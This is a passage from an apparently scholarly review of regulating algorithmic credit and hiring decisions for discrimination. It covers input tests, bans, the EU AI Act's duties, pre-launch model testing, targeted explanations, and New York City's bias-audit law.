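This approach also differs from the search for a less discriminatory algorithm. In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, ten traditional variables predict default with 85% accuracy, and using thousands of variables raises this to 90% but widens the racial gap. A plaintiff searching for an alternative would compare models that perform about as well as the new one, and might find none with a smaller gap. Bartlett and colleagues argue that the extra accuracy does not justify the wider gap, because the more accurate model may still penalize minority borrowers who would repay. Their test is stricter than the search in this respect, but more lenient in that a firm whose inputs all pass may keep any gap that remains.

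### Where the test goes wrong

The test depends on an unbiased measure of the target. Bartlett and colleagues discuss an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It measured sickness by the cost of past treatment, and Black patients had cost less than white patients who were equally ill. If a tester regressed the algorithm's inputs on cost, the residuals could show no bias, because the bias would be in the target itself. The tester therefore needs a second measure of the target that is not suspected of the same bias. In the simulation, managers' ratings of strength undervalued strong women, and Bartlett and colleagues exposed this by testing the ratings against muscle mass. Such a check is harder for lenders, because they have no repayment records for rejected applicants.

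A firm can also set the bar too high. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a transit authority required police applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. Most women failed, and the authority conceded that officers would never have to do this on duty. An unbiased measure of running speed would pass steps 2 and 3, so the tester has to catch the problem at step 1 by asking how much speed the job needs. The appeals court held that a cutoff with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum qualifications for the job.

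Large samples cause another difficulty. When Bartlett and colleagues repeated the simulation with two million employees, the muscle-mass measure failed, although they had built it without bias. The women's shortfall was a trivial 0.13 percentage points, but it was statistically significant in so large a sample. They recommend also checking how often a randomly chosen woman does worse than a randomly chosen man, which was about half the time in this simulation. Whatever the measure, somebody has to decide how large a residual correlation is too large, so an input rule of this type needs a numerical threshold, much as the four-fifths rule does.

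The most serious gap is that the worked version of the test examines one input at a time and assumes a straight-line relationship, so it can miss combinations of variables like those that revealed race in the mortgage simulation. A lender could have forty inputs that each pass and a model that still tracks race closely. Bartlett and colleagues say that testers could rerun the regression on transformed versions of the inputs, but they leave the problem to later work.

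The test answers the evasion objection for single proxies but gives up most of the simplicity that made input rules attractive. The regulator now needs the training data, a sound measure of the target and each person's group. The test also reduces accuracy. Adding sex to the model could correct a biased input, but scoring women differently is disparate treatment, so Bartlett and colleagues drop the input instead. They argue that the law has long accepted this loss of accuracy, and that the loss gives firms a reason to find better measures, as the Court told the prison to do.

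The paper presents the test as a statistical version of disparate-impact law, which the CFPB no longer recognizes for car loans, so the test has a narrower legal basis than when the paper was written.

### When a ban is the best choice

Bartlett and colleagues would remove every input that fails their test. Liang and colleagues ask when a regulator who cares about both accuracy and fairness should ban an input at all. In their model, a firm chooses the algorithm and cares only about errors. The regulator cannot change the algorithm but controls the inputs, and can ban one, add random noise to it or make it coarser. Administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, coarsened an input in 1997, when they gave the law school's admissions committee test scores grouped into bands.

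Let *e*ᵣ and *e*ᵦ be the average error for two groups, red and blue. The model assumes that any regulator prefers an outcome in which both errors and the gap between them, |*e*ᵣ − *e*ᵦ|, are smaller. Beyond that, one regulator may want the fewest errors overall, while another may care only about the gap. A ban is a clear mistake if every such regulator could do better without it.

Whether it is a mistake depends on a property called group balance. Each group has an algorithm that makes the fewest errors about its members. The inputs are balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm. For instance, frequent changes of address might signal career moves among rich borrowers and evictions among poor ones, so a model tuned to either group makes more errors about the other. The inputs are skewed if one group has the lower error under both algorithms. This tends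 to happen when the data are better for one group, as with college entrance tests that predict grades more accurately for students from high-income families.

Liang and colleagues prove the following:

- **Banning the protected characteristic.** If the remaining inputs are balanced (strictly, so that neither group ties), every regulator does worse under the ban. If they are not, at least one regulator loses nothing by it. This result assumes that the firm would rather use the inputs in the way that suits either group best than have no information.
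- **Banning another input while the protected characteristic is available.** Every regulator does worse, provided the banned input would change the best decision for someone in the group with the higher error. In the special case where the two groups' lowest possible errors are equal, the input has to matter for both groups.
- **Banning another input while the protected characteristic is unavailable.** A ban can be the best choice for a regulator who cares enough about the gap.

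The paper's example of the last result can be restated as lending. The red and blue groups are the same size, and half of each would repay. The lender has only one informative input, which identifies good borrowers perfectly in the red group but is right only 60% of the time in the blue group. With the input, the lender is wrong about none of the red applicants and 40% of the blue ones. Without it, the lender can only guess and is wrong about half of each group. A regulator who wants the smallest gap in error rates therefore bans the input, which increases mistakes for both groups.

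That is an uncomfortable argument for a ban, and the example also allows a better option. If the lender could know each applicant's group, the regulator could blur the input for red applicants until the lender was wrong about 40% of them as well. Error rates would then be equal across groups and lower than under the ban. But identical people would have different chances because of their group. Liang and colleagues observe that the algorithm could remain formally blind to group, since the regulator would do the blurring beforehand. US courts would probably see little difference, given the Supreme Court's hostility in *Ricci* to adjusting results by race. Where the law rules out blurring by group, a ban on an informative input is easier to defend.

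The theorems do not show that a regulator should simply let lenders use race. They compare a ban with the best possible use of the characteristic, which may mean releasing it in a blurred form, and Liang and colleagues warn that full disclosure can be worse than none. A regulator would also have to know how the inputs relate to repayment in each group. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) shows how to estimate from data which combinations of group errors are achievable, so the condition can at least be measured. The model also counts only errors, so it does not address the view, as in *Manhart*, that using a fact against someone can be wrong even when the prediction is good.

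### Requiring firms to plan

The argument for design-process rules comes from the regulation of dangerous physical processes. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, observe that a regulator can step in when a firm plans, when it acts or when its results appear. A technology standard prescribes the equipment or method, and a performance standard sets the result the firm must achieve. Management-based regulation requires the firm to analyze its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, document that it follows the plan.

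The best type of regulation depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and how much firms and their technology vary. If results are easy to measure, a performance standard is attractive because each firm can find its own cheapest way to comply. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and prescribe it. Both approaches work poorly when results are hard to measure and firms differ, and this is where Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules. Firms know their own operations better than the regulator does, and these rules make them use that knowledge.

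Meat safety rules show how regulating a production process works. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not detect microbes. Laboratory tests cover few samples, and the results sometimes arrive after the meat has shipped. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what it did when something went wrong. The plants choose the limits and the equipment themselves.

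In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) applies the argument to algorithms. Models vary in type, training data and use, and they change as their developers update them, so a regulator could hardly tell each firm how to build its model. He also thinks agencies usually cannot turn goals such as "fair" or "explainable" into measurable results. He concludes that management-based regulation is an obvious option.

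Only half of this argument is convincing for lending. Lenders' models do differ, but approvals and interest rates are easier to measure than microbes in meat. Regulators have not agreed on which gap matters, and a planning duty leaves that decision to the firm. The argument is stronger for hiring, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and "good performance" may be a matter of opinion.

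Critics of design-process rules often object that a firm can document everything and still make bad decisions. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when this will happen. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Without regulation, a firm plans if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

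If a bank thinks searching for a model with a smaller racial gap is too expensive, but the search would usually find a change that also earns money, the regulator only needs to require the search. Massachusetts relied on this logic when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing them, but not to carry the plans out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they identified. But if the fairer model would cost the bank money, requiring a search would produce only paperwork, so the regulator also has to make the bank adopt the model. Coglianese and Lazer think this second situation is probably the most common.

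Requiring firms to fix the problems they find, without requiring them to look, can backfire. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a gain of $1 million, planning is worth $100,000 to it on average, so it will plan if doing so costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator forces it to fix for $2 million, the average value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm won't plan. Similarly, a law that punished banks for known disparities without obliging them to investigate would give them a reason not to look.

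The Department of Agriculture did not rely on plans alone. It added limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so a plant with perfect paperwork could still fail. This answers the complaint about documents well, but only by reintroducing an output rule. The planning duty is also hard to word. If the law requires only "appropriate" procedures, inspectors cannot tell who has complied, but if it lists every step, firms lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Coglianese also concedes that the evidence of long-term success is unclear and that assessments can turn into "rote paperwork exercises" once the initial effort fades.

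### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Coglianese classified the EU's AI Act as management-based when it was still a proposal, and the version adopted in 2024 fits that description. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the organization that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit model is a provider.

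Article 9 requires the bank to run a risk-management system for the whole life of the model. The bank must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must estimate how serious they are, update the analysis with what it learns after launch, and adopt measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the model before launch against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The bank can choose the thresholds, as long as they suit the model's purpose.

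Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The provider must record where the data came from and how it prepared them, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of the hospital algorithm would have had to write down that it was using cost as a proxy for sickness, and a competent reviewer might have questioned that.

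Unlike an input ban, Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, allows a provider to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A bank can use the data to check its model without using them to score applicants.

Before launch, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43. This is a self-assessment for credit, hiring and insurance systems, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The bank checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the model as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The bank must repeat the assessment if it later modifies the model substantially.

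A bank could do all this, record that its model rejects one ethnic group more often, judge the remaining risk acceptable and launch the model, because the Act sets no maximum gap in rejection rates. Supporters can reply that the bank has had to check for a gap and keep records that the authorities can examine if people complain. That is an advantage over a lender that never checked. Whether the bank narrows the gap still depends on its own interests or on other law, such as the EU's bans on discrimination, and the planning model predicts that it will often choose not to.

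Nobody can yet observe how banks respond, because the EU has delayed the duties. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for systems on the high-risk list, and a year later for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. In July the National Law Review reported that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to lenders, employers and insurers. Under the Act as adopted, a system already in use when the duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank that launches a credit model before the deadline may be able to run it for years without meeting Articles 9 and 10.

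## The case for testing the model before it is used

A regulator can test a bank's model after training and before launch, and stop the bank from using it if it fails. Gillis's outcome test works this way.

Economists have made a broader case for testing models. They argue that investigators can experiment on a model in ways they cannot on a person, and that testing it lets them tell bad decisions from bad luck.

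### Experiments on a decision-maker

Kleinberg and colleagues begin by arguing that an investigator can learn little about how a person made a decision. If a manager hires a man over a woman, the investigator can ask why, but the manager may lie or may not know. The manager also cannot reliably say what would have happened if the woman's résumé had carried a man's name. The paper cites an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent about six seconds on each résumé, which leaves little reasoning to recover.

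Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. This is strong evidence about employers as a group, but as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it cannot establish that a particular employer discriminated in a particular decision.

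An investigator can repeat the résumé experiment thousands of times on a single model by changing one entry in a file and running the model again, and no run affects the next.

These experiments show how a model behaves. To find out why, the investigator needs to know what went into it, so Kleinberg and colleagues would require firms to store the training data and every other component for inspection. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become harder to detect than it is now. The investigator can trace a gap to a particular choice by changing that choice and retraining the model. For example, if an employer collected rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates, she can add the missing rankings, retrain, and see how far the gap narrows. She can also catch a firm that deliberately trained its model badly, because her own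 version will be noticeably more accurate on the same data.

### A game between a lender and a regulator

Gillis and colleagues compare the possible rules in a small game. A firm chooses a policy *f*, which turns facts about an applicant into a decision. The firm wants profit, and the regulator wants utility, which may also include fairness or financial stability. Profit and utility both depend on the deployment state θ, the conditions in which the firm will use the policy, such as a boom or a recession. When the firm trains its model, it does not know θ. It has only a training signal τ, the data available at that stage, which gives partial information about θ. Both sides know how informative τ is. The regulator has separate costs for checking the inputs, the trained model and the results.

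In the paper's example, a lender has three policies. The risky one lends to many people, the conservative one lends only to very safe borrowers, and the imprecise one adds random noise and suits nobody. The economy is either stable (the high state) or unstable (the low state).

| Policy | Lender's profit: high / low | Regulator's utility: high / low | Visible result: high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
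| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Bad / bad |

The lender earns the most from the risky policy in either state. The regulator prefers that policy in the high state, because more people get credit, but the conservative one in the low state, when marginal borrowers cannot repay.

The training data look good with probability 3/4, in which case the state is high with probability 2/3. Otherwise the data look bad, and the state is certain to be low. When the data look good, the regulator also prefers the risky policy, which gives it 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1 = 3 on average, compared with 2 for the conservative one. The two sides therefore disagree only when the data look bad.

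With no rule, the lender always chooses the risky policy. The two states are equally likely overall, so its average profit is 4 and the regulator's average utility is 2. If the regulator bans the risky policy in advance, the lender always chooses the conservative one. Its average profit falls to 2.5, but the regulator's average utility stays at 2 because the ban's losses in good times offset its gains in bad times.

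A severe penalty for bad results does no better. Suppose the regulator cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the result is bad, whether the lender behaved badly or had bad luck. After a good signal, the risky policy now earns the lender 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2 on average, and the conservative one earns 3. The lender therefore stops taking risks that the regulator would have welcomed, and the averages are again 2.5 and 2.

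Testing the model before launch avoids this. The regulator pays *c* to examine the policy together with the training data, and allows the risky policy only if the data look good. The regulator's average utility is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75, minus *c*, and the lender earns 3.75. The test is worth its cost if *c* is below 0.75.

The regulator can also wait, and examine the policy and the training data only if the lender took the risk and the low state arrived. It then cuts the profit to −6 only if the data had looked bad. A lender with bad data knows it would lose 6, so it chooses the conservative policy. A lender with good data takes the risk, because it can show afterwards that the data justified it. Good data followed by the low state occurs ¾ × 1/3 = ¼ of the time, so the regulator pays *c*/4 on average and its utility is 2.75 − *c*/4. The lender still earns 3.75.

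### When a penalty on results is enough

In the example, a smaller penalty would be cheaper than either test. If the regulator cuts the lender's profit to 0 after a bad result, rather than to −6, the risky policy earns the lender 2/3 × 6 = 4 after a good signal, more than the conservative policy's 3. After a bad signal it earns 0, less than the conservative policy's 1. The lender therefore takes the risk only after a good signal, as the regulator wants, and the regulator gets the full 2.75 without examining the model. The lender earns 3.25, because it loses its profit of 2 in the quarter of cases where it takes the risk after a good signal and the result is bad.

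| Rule | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Lender's profit | Regulator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risky | Risky | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky policy | Conservative | Conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Profit cut to −6 after bad results | Conservative | Conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Profit cut to 0 after bad results | Risky | Conservative | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Model test before launch | Risky | Conservative | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
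| Model test only after bad results | Risky | Conservative | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

Gillis and colleagues expect the mild penalty to fail if a bad signal leaves some chance of the high state. For example, if the high state follows bad data 40% of the time, the risky policy earns the lender 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the conservative one earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The lender now chooses the risky policy, although it gives the regulator a utility of only 1.4, against 2 from the conservative one. Cutting the risky policy's profit in the low state to −1 would restore the right incentive, since the policy would then earn 1.8. But a lender that can go bankrupt may have nothing left for the regulator to take. If the penalty cannot push profit below zero, the lender still expects 2.4 from the risky policy, so the test that follows bad results also fails and only the test before launch prevents that choice.

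The strength of the case for testing in advance depends on how much a regulator can take from a firm in penalties afterwards and how well the training data predict the conditions of use. Gillis and colleagues accept that checking results may be enough when penalties work and the training data closely match the conditions of use.

The example also favors delayed testing by assuming that the regulator can check inputs and results at no cost. If measuring results costs *k*, the delayed test costs *k* + *c*/4, so it is cheaper than testing every model in advance only if *k* is less than 3*c*/4. Counting a bank's approvals may be cheap, but it is expensive to wait years to learn whether an employer's hires worked out.

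The delayed test may also be hard to sustain. If it deters lenders as intended, every audit that follows a bad result clears the lender. A regulator that keeps paying for audits and never finds a violation will come under pressure to stop, and once lenders expect it to stop, they have no reason to comply. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator sticks to its announced policy, and they leave the case where it might not for later work.

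### What full disclosure would achieve

In the game, a regulator that pays *c* learns everything about the policy. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) ask what regulation would be best if firms had to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule in full.

In their model, some employers are prejudiced against a disadvantaged group, and the regulator cannot tell which ones. Workers in that group are, on average, as productive as other workers who match them on other characteristics. When people make the hiring decisions, allowing employers to consider more information about applicants helps them find good workers, but it also gives prejudiced employers more ways to screen out the group they dislike. The best available rules, like existing law, ban the use of the protected characteristic and check for disparate impact, but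 some discrimination remains.

Disclosure removes the dilemma, because the regulator can find out which characteristics predict productivity. For example, if an employer gives points for playing rugby and says that players make better salespeople, the regulator can train a model on the employer's own records and see whether rugby predicts sales. If it does not, the employer must stop giving the points. With disclosure, the best rule lets employers use any characteristic that predicts productivity. In the theoretical model, employers for whom the same characteristics predict productivity must all hire the same people, and discrimination falls to zero.

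Rambachan and colleagues also prove what they call an equity irrelevance result. A decision-maker who wants both efficiency and equity should train the algorithm the same way as one who wants only efficiency, using all the data, including biased records that still carry some information. Her concern for equity should change only how she uses the predictions, for example where she sets the cutoff. This approach conflicts with input rules, which discard information to make the result fairer. It also conflicts with US law if the data include race or if the cutoff differs by group.

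Both conclusions assume that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict. A police department that trains a model to predict how many arrests applicants will make will hire different officers from one that wants good relations with the neighborhood, and an audit of the data cannot determine which goal is right. The hospital algorithm that measured sickness by the cost of care went wrong in its choice of outcome, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. Employers could also defend different hiring rules by arguing that their jobs differ. The zero-discrimination result is best read as showing what disclosure could achieve where a firm's goal is settled and easy to measure, which is closer to true of predicting loan repayment than of predicting who will be a good employee.

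### Explanations aimed at the disagreement

Regulators will rarely have full access to a model. It may have too many parameters for anyone to describe, or the lender may refuse to reveal it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator who can use only a simplified explanation of the model, a linear regression of its scores on a handful of variables. The regression shows roughly how the score rises or falls with each variable. The regulator sets the coefficients the regression must have, and the lender can build any model that produces them.

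The lender's best response is to change its score only as far as the explanation requires. If *f* is the score it would have chosen, *x* the few variables in the explanation, *b* their coefficients in the lender's score and *b*\* the coefficients the regulator demands, the lender will use

*f* + (*b*\* − *b*) · *x*.

Everything the explanation does not cover stays as the lender wanted it, so the choice of variables is critical. Many standard tools pick the variables that account for most of the variation in the score. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an agnostic explainer and show that it is generally worse than a targeted explainer, which uses the variables that best capture the difference between what the lender wants and what the regulator wants.

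They illustrate this with a hiring manager who scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether their résumé has gaps. The degree accounts for more of the variation in scores, so an agnostic explainer reports how the score treats degrees. If men and women differ in résumé gaps rather than in degrees, the manager can satisfy the regulator on degrees and go on penalizing gaps. The lending game has a similar problem. The risky and conservative policies may resemble each other more than either resembles the noisy, imprecise one, so a general summary could distinguish only the imprecise policy, which nobody disagrees about.

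A regulator could avoid explanations by allowing only models simple enough to understand completely. The theory gives a condition for when this is worse. Let *p* be the score the regulator would prefer. The complex model with an explanation is better for the regulator when

min E[(*f* − *p* − *b* · *x*)²] < min E[(*p* − *b* · *x*)²],

where each side takes the best available coefficients *b*. In words, a few variables must capture the disagreement between the two parties better than they capture the regulator's ideal score. Simple models win if the disagreement is very large or very complicated, or if a simple model would predict almost as well anyway.

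### A test on credit-card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their hypothetical lender used 518 variables to predict who would repay over the next two years, and approved anyone with a predicted chance of at least 85%. The files do not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each person's name and address. They tested the models on a fifth of the files, which they had kept out of the training.

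| Model | Approval gap (majority minus minority, percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

Each explainer used five variables. The agnostic one mostly picked records of past trouble, such as late payments. The targeted one mostly picked variables that reflect access to credit, such as the average limit on a person's cards. In the unconstrained model's explanation, someone whose average limit was one standard deviation below the mean had a predicted default rate about 4 points higher, other things equal. With the regulator's coefficient, that person's predicted rate was about 0.8 points lower.

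These results support the theory, since the constrained complex models were both fairer and more accurate than the simple ones. But the constraint reduced accuracy more than it seems to have. In the same study, a commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted constraint. By this measure, the constraint erased the lender's entire gain from using 518 variables instead of an off-the-shelf score. The near-zero approval gap also depends on the 85% cutoff. Average predicted repayment still differed by 4 points between the groups, down from 10, so a gap could reappear at another cutoff or in interest rates based on the predictions.

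In a second experiment, the regulator was concerned instead that the lender's model would predict badly in a downturn. Either explainer reduced the error in the downturn from 0.178 to about 0.156. The variables that best describe the score were also good predictors of default in bad times. Targeting matters most when the regulator's concern has little to do with the model's main purpose, as with race.

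The targeted explainer also has a legal problem. In the theory, a regulator who dislikes gaps prefers the score

*p* = *f* − *λ* / [2*m*(1 − *m*)] × (*g* − *m*),

where *f* is predicted repayment, *λ* measures how much the regulator dislikes the gap, *m* is the majority group's share of applicants and *g* is the probability, judging from the file, that this applicant belongs to the majority. If *m* is 0.8 and *λ* is 0.032, an applicant whose file suggests a 30% chance of being in the majority gains 5 points, and one whose file suggests 95% loses 1.5. The lender never uses anyone's race. But the regulator has deliberately adjusted scores by a proxy for it, and after *Ricci* a US court would probably be suspicious. A regulator could reduce that risk by using the explanation only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

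### Stress tests on a standard set of applicants

The other practical method, which Gillis's outcome test also uses, is to run the model on a fixed set of applicants. Gillis and colleagues compare it to the stress tests that bank regulators use, in which a bank estimates its losses in a hypothetical recession. A stress test examines how the model behaves on a few applicants, whereas an explainer examines how it behaves on a few variables. Gillis and colleagues think the stress test may be easier to carry out and that it suits disagreements about particular kinds of people rather than particular variables.

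Examining a model's variables can mislead because very different formulas can make nearly the same decisions, a problem that a stress test avoids. In a simulation with the Boston mortgage records and invented defaults, researchers drew ten samples from the same population and fitted the same type of model to each. The models could use more than eighty variables, and the ones selected varied widely from sample to sample. Yet the distributions of predicted risk for white, Black and Hispanic applicants were similar across the models compared. An examiner who relied on the list of variables would have reached different conclusions about models that made similar predictions for each group.

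The lender does not need to collect data on race for the test, because the regulator's file already contains it. This helps with car loans and credit cards, where lenders, unlike mortgage lenders, do not have to record race.

The result depends on which applicants the regulator puts in the file. In another simulation with the Boston records, a single model scored applicants from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and from the more rural areas around it. Predicted risk differed clearly by race in Suffolk County but hardly at all elsewhere, so a lender could pass on one file and fail on another with the same model. Using one file for all lenders, as in Gillis's test, makes their results comparable, but a regulator that wants to know how a lender affects the neighborhoods it serves needs a file that resembles those neighborhoods. Both simulations used invented defaults, so they show how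 much the choice of file can matter but not how large real gaps are.

As with Gillis's test, the regulator still has to decide how large a difference between similar applicants it will accept.

### Access, changing conditions and updates

All of these methods require the regulator to obtain the model, or at least to run it, and to employ people who understand the results. Gillis and colleagues raise the possibility of a market in which private firms certify models, but someone would then have to supervise those firms. An agency with a small staff also has to choose between a small lender that is probably breaking the rules and a large one that is less likely to be breaking them but would harm more people if it were. Gillis and colleagues do not model that choice. Firms may also limit what auditors can see or give them misleading explanations, which makes the cost of a test hard to predict.

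Even a thorough test shows only how a model performs under the conditions of the test. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a model's predictions are reliable only while new cases resemble its training data. They expect this to hold reasonably well from one day's credit-card applicants to the next, but a recession or a new marketing campaign could change who applies and who repays. Gillis and colleagues draw a comparison with car safety. US regulators hold a car to safety standards before manufacturers sell it, and can still order a recall when it fails on the road. The comparison suggests that a tested model still needs monitoring once it is in use, along with some equivalent of a recall.

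Updates make testing before use harder. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to systems whose training program, model and data are fixed and stored. Search engines and online advertisers retrain so often that they may keep no record of the version that made a given decision. Most lending and hiring models change more slowly, but a lender that retrains every month would need twelve tests a year, each at cost *c*. One answer is to test fully only when results look bad, if the law requires firms to keep every version. Gillis and colleagues suggest examining the procedure that turns data into a model instead of each resulting model, but they caution that training often involves manual steps that are hard to capture.

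A model test also leaves out what employees do with the score. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that, with proper records, an investigator can at least see each case in which a person overrode the algorithm. A firm that never used a model has no such record. A lender that expects to fail the test could go back to loan officers, unless regulators check the results of human decisions at least as strictly as those of tested models.

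## How well regulators can monitor outputs

An output rule works only if somebody can measure a firm's results. The best evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to measure how their hiring software treats people of different sexes and races. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because the law does not require employers to narrow any gaps they find, it provides evidence on whether outputs can be monitored, but not on whether a limit on them would work.

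### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight in its decisions, but not to one that gives the score 30% and an interview 40%.

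An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor reports the share of each group that the tool advances or, if the tool scores candidates, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

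The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies once it has published the figure and notified candidates. According to Wright and colleagues, the idea was that job seekers would avoid unfair employers, and that employers would fear the EEOC, the federal agency for job discrimination. Both pressures give an employer with a bad ratio a reason to hide it. A discrimination case can cost more than the fine, which is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation.

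Federal enforcement is now a weaker threat to employers. The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the protection that disparate-impact law gives workers. Employers may be less afraid to publish a low ratio as a result, but they also have less reason to fix it.

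### Who posts an audit

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell students to look, as a job seeker would, for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

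These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be waiting for an auditor, prefer not to publish its audit, notify candidates by email, or have posted the documents somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count employers that complied but not those that failed to, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

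For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law.

This problem comes from how the city wrote its law, not from output rules in general. Most mortgage lenders, for instance, must report their applications and each applicant's race to the federal government, and a lender cannot exempt itself by deciding that its software plays a minor role.

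A regulator who relied on the posted audits would also probably underestimate the gaps between groups. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who carry out such audits said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

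### What the published audits measure

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

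In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios among Wright and colleagues' 386, because they counted individual ratios rather than audits. Their ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough check, because real ratios are not independent and the two samples differ. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

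Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race, so the audit would find hardly any gap whatever the tool did. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

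About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a gap at one of them. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.5. Its auditor adds the records of other employers, which advanced 950 of 1,900 men and 895 of 1,900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

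The prescribed measure can also understate the disparity produced by a tool that scores candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 53 men and 47 women score above the median. An auditor can comply with the rules by reporting only the ratio of the women's rate to the men's, which is 0.89. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43.

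Gerchick and colleagues also found that 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1. This should be impossible, since the law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate. Auditors had different interpretations of the rule for choosing the comparison group, so two auditors could report different ratios for the same data.

### Applicants whose race is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and the impact ratio leaves them out. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half.

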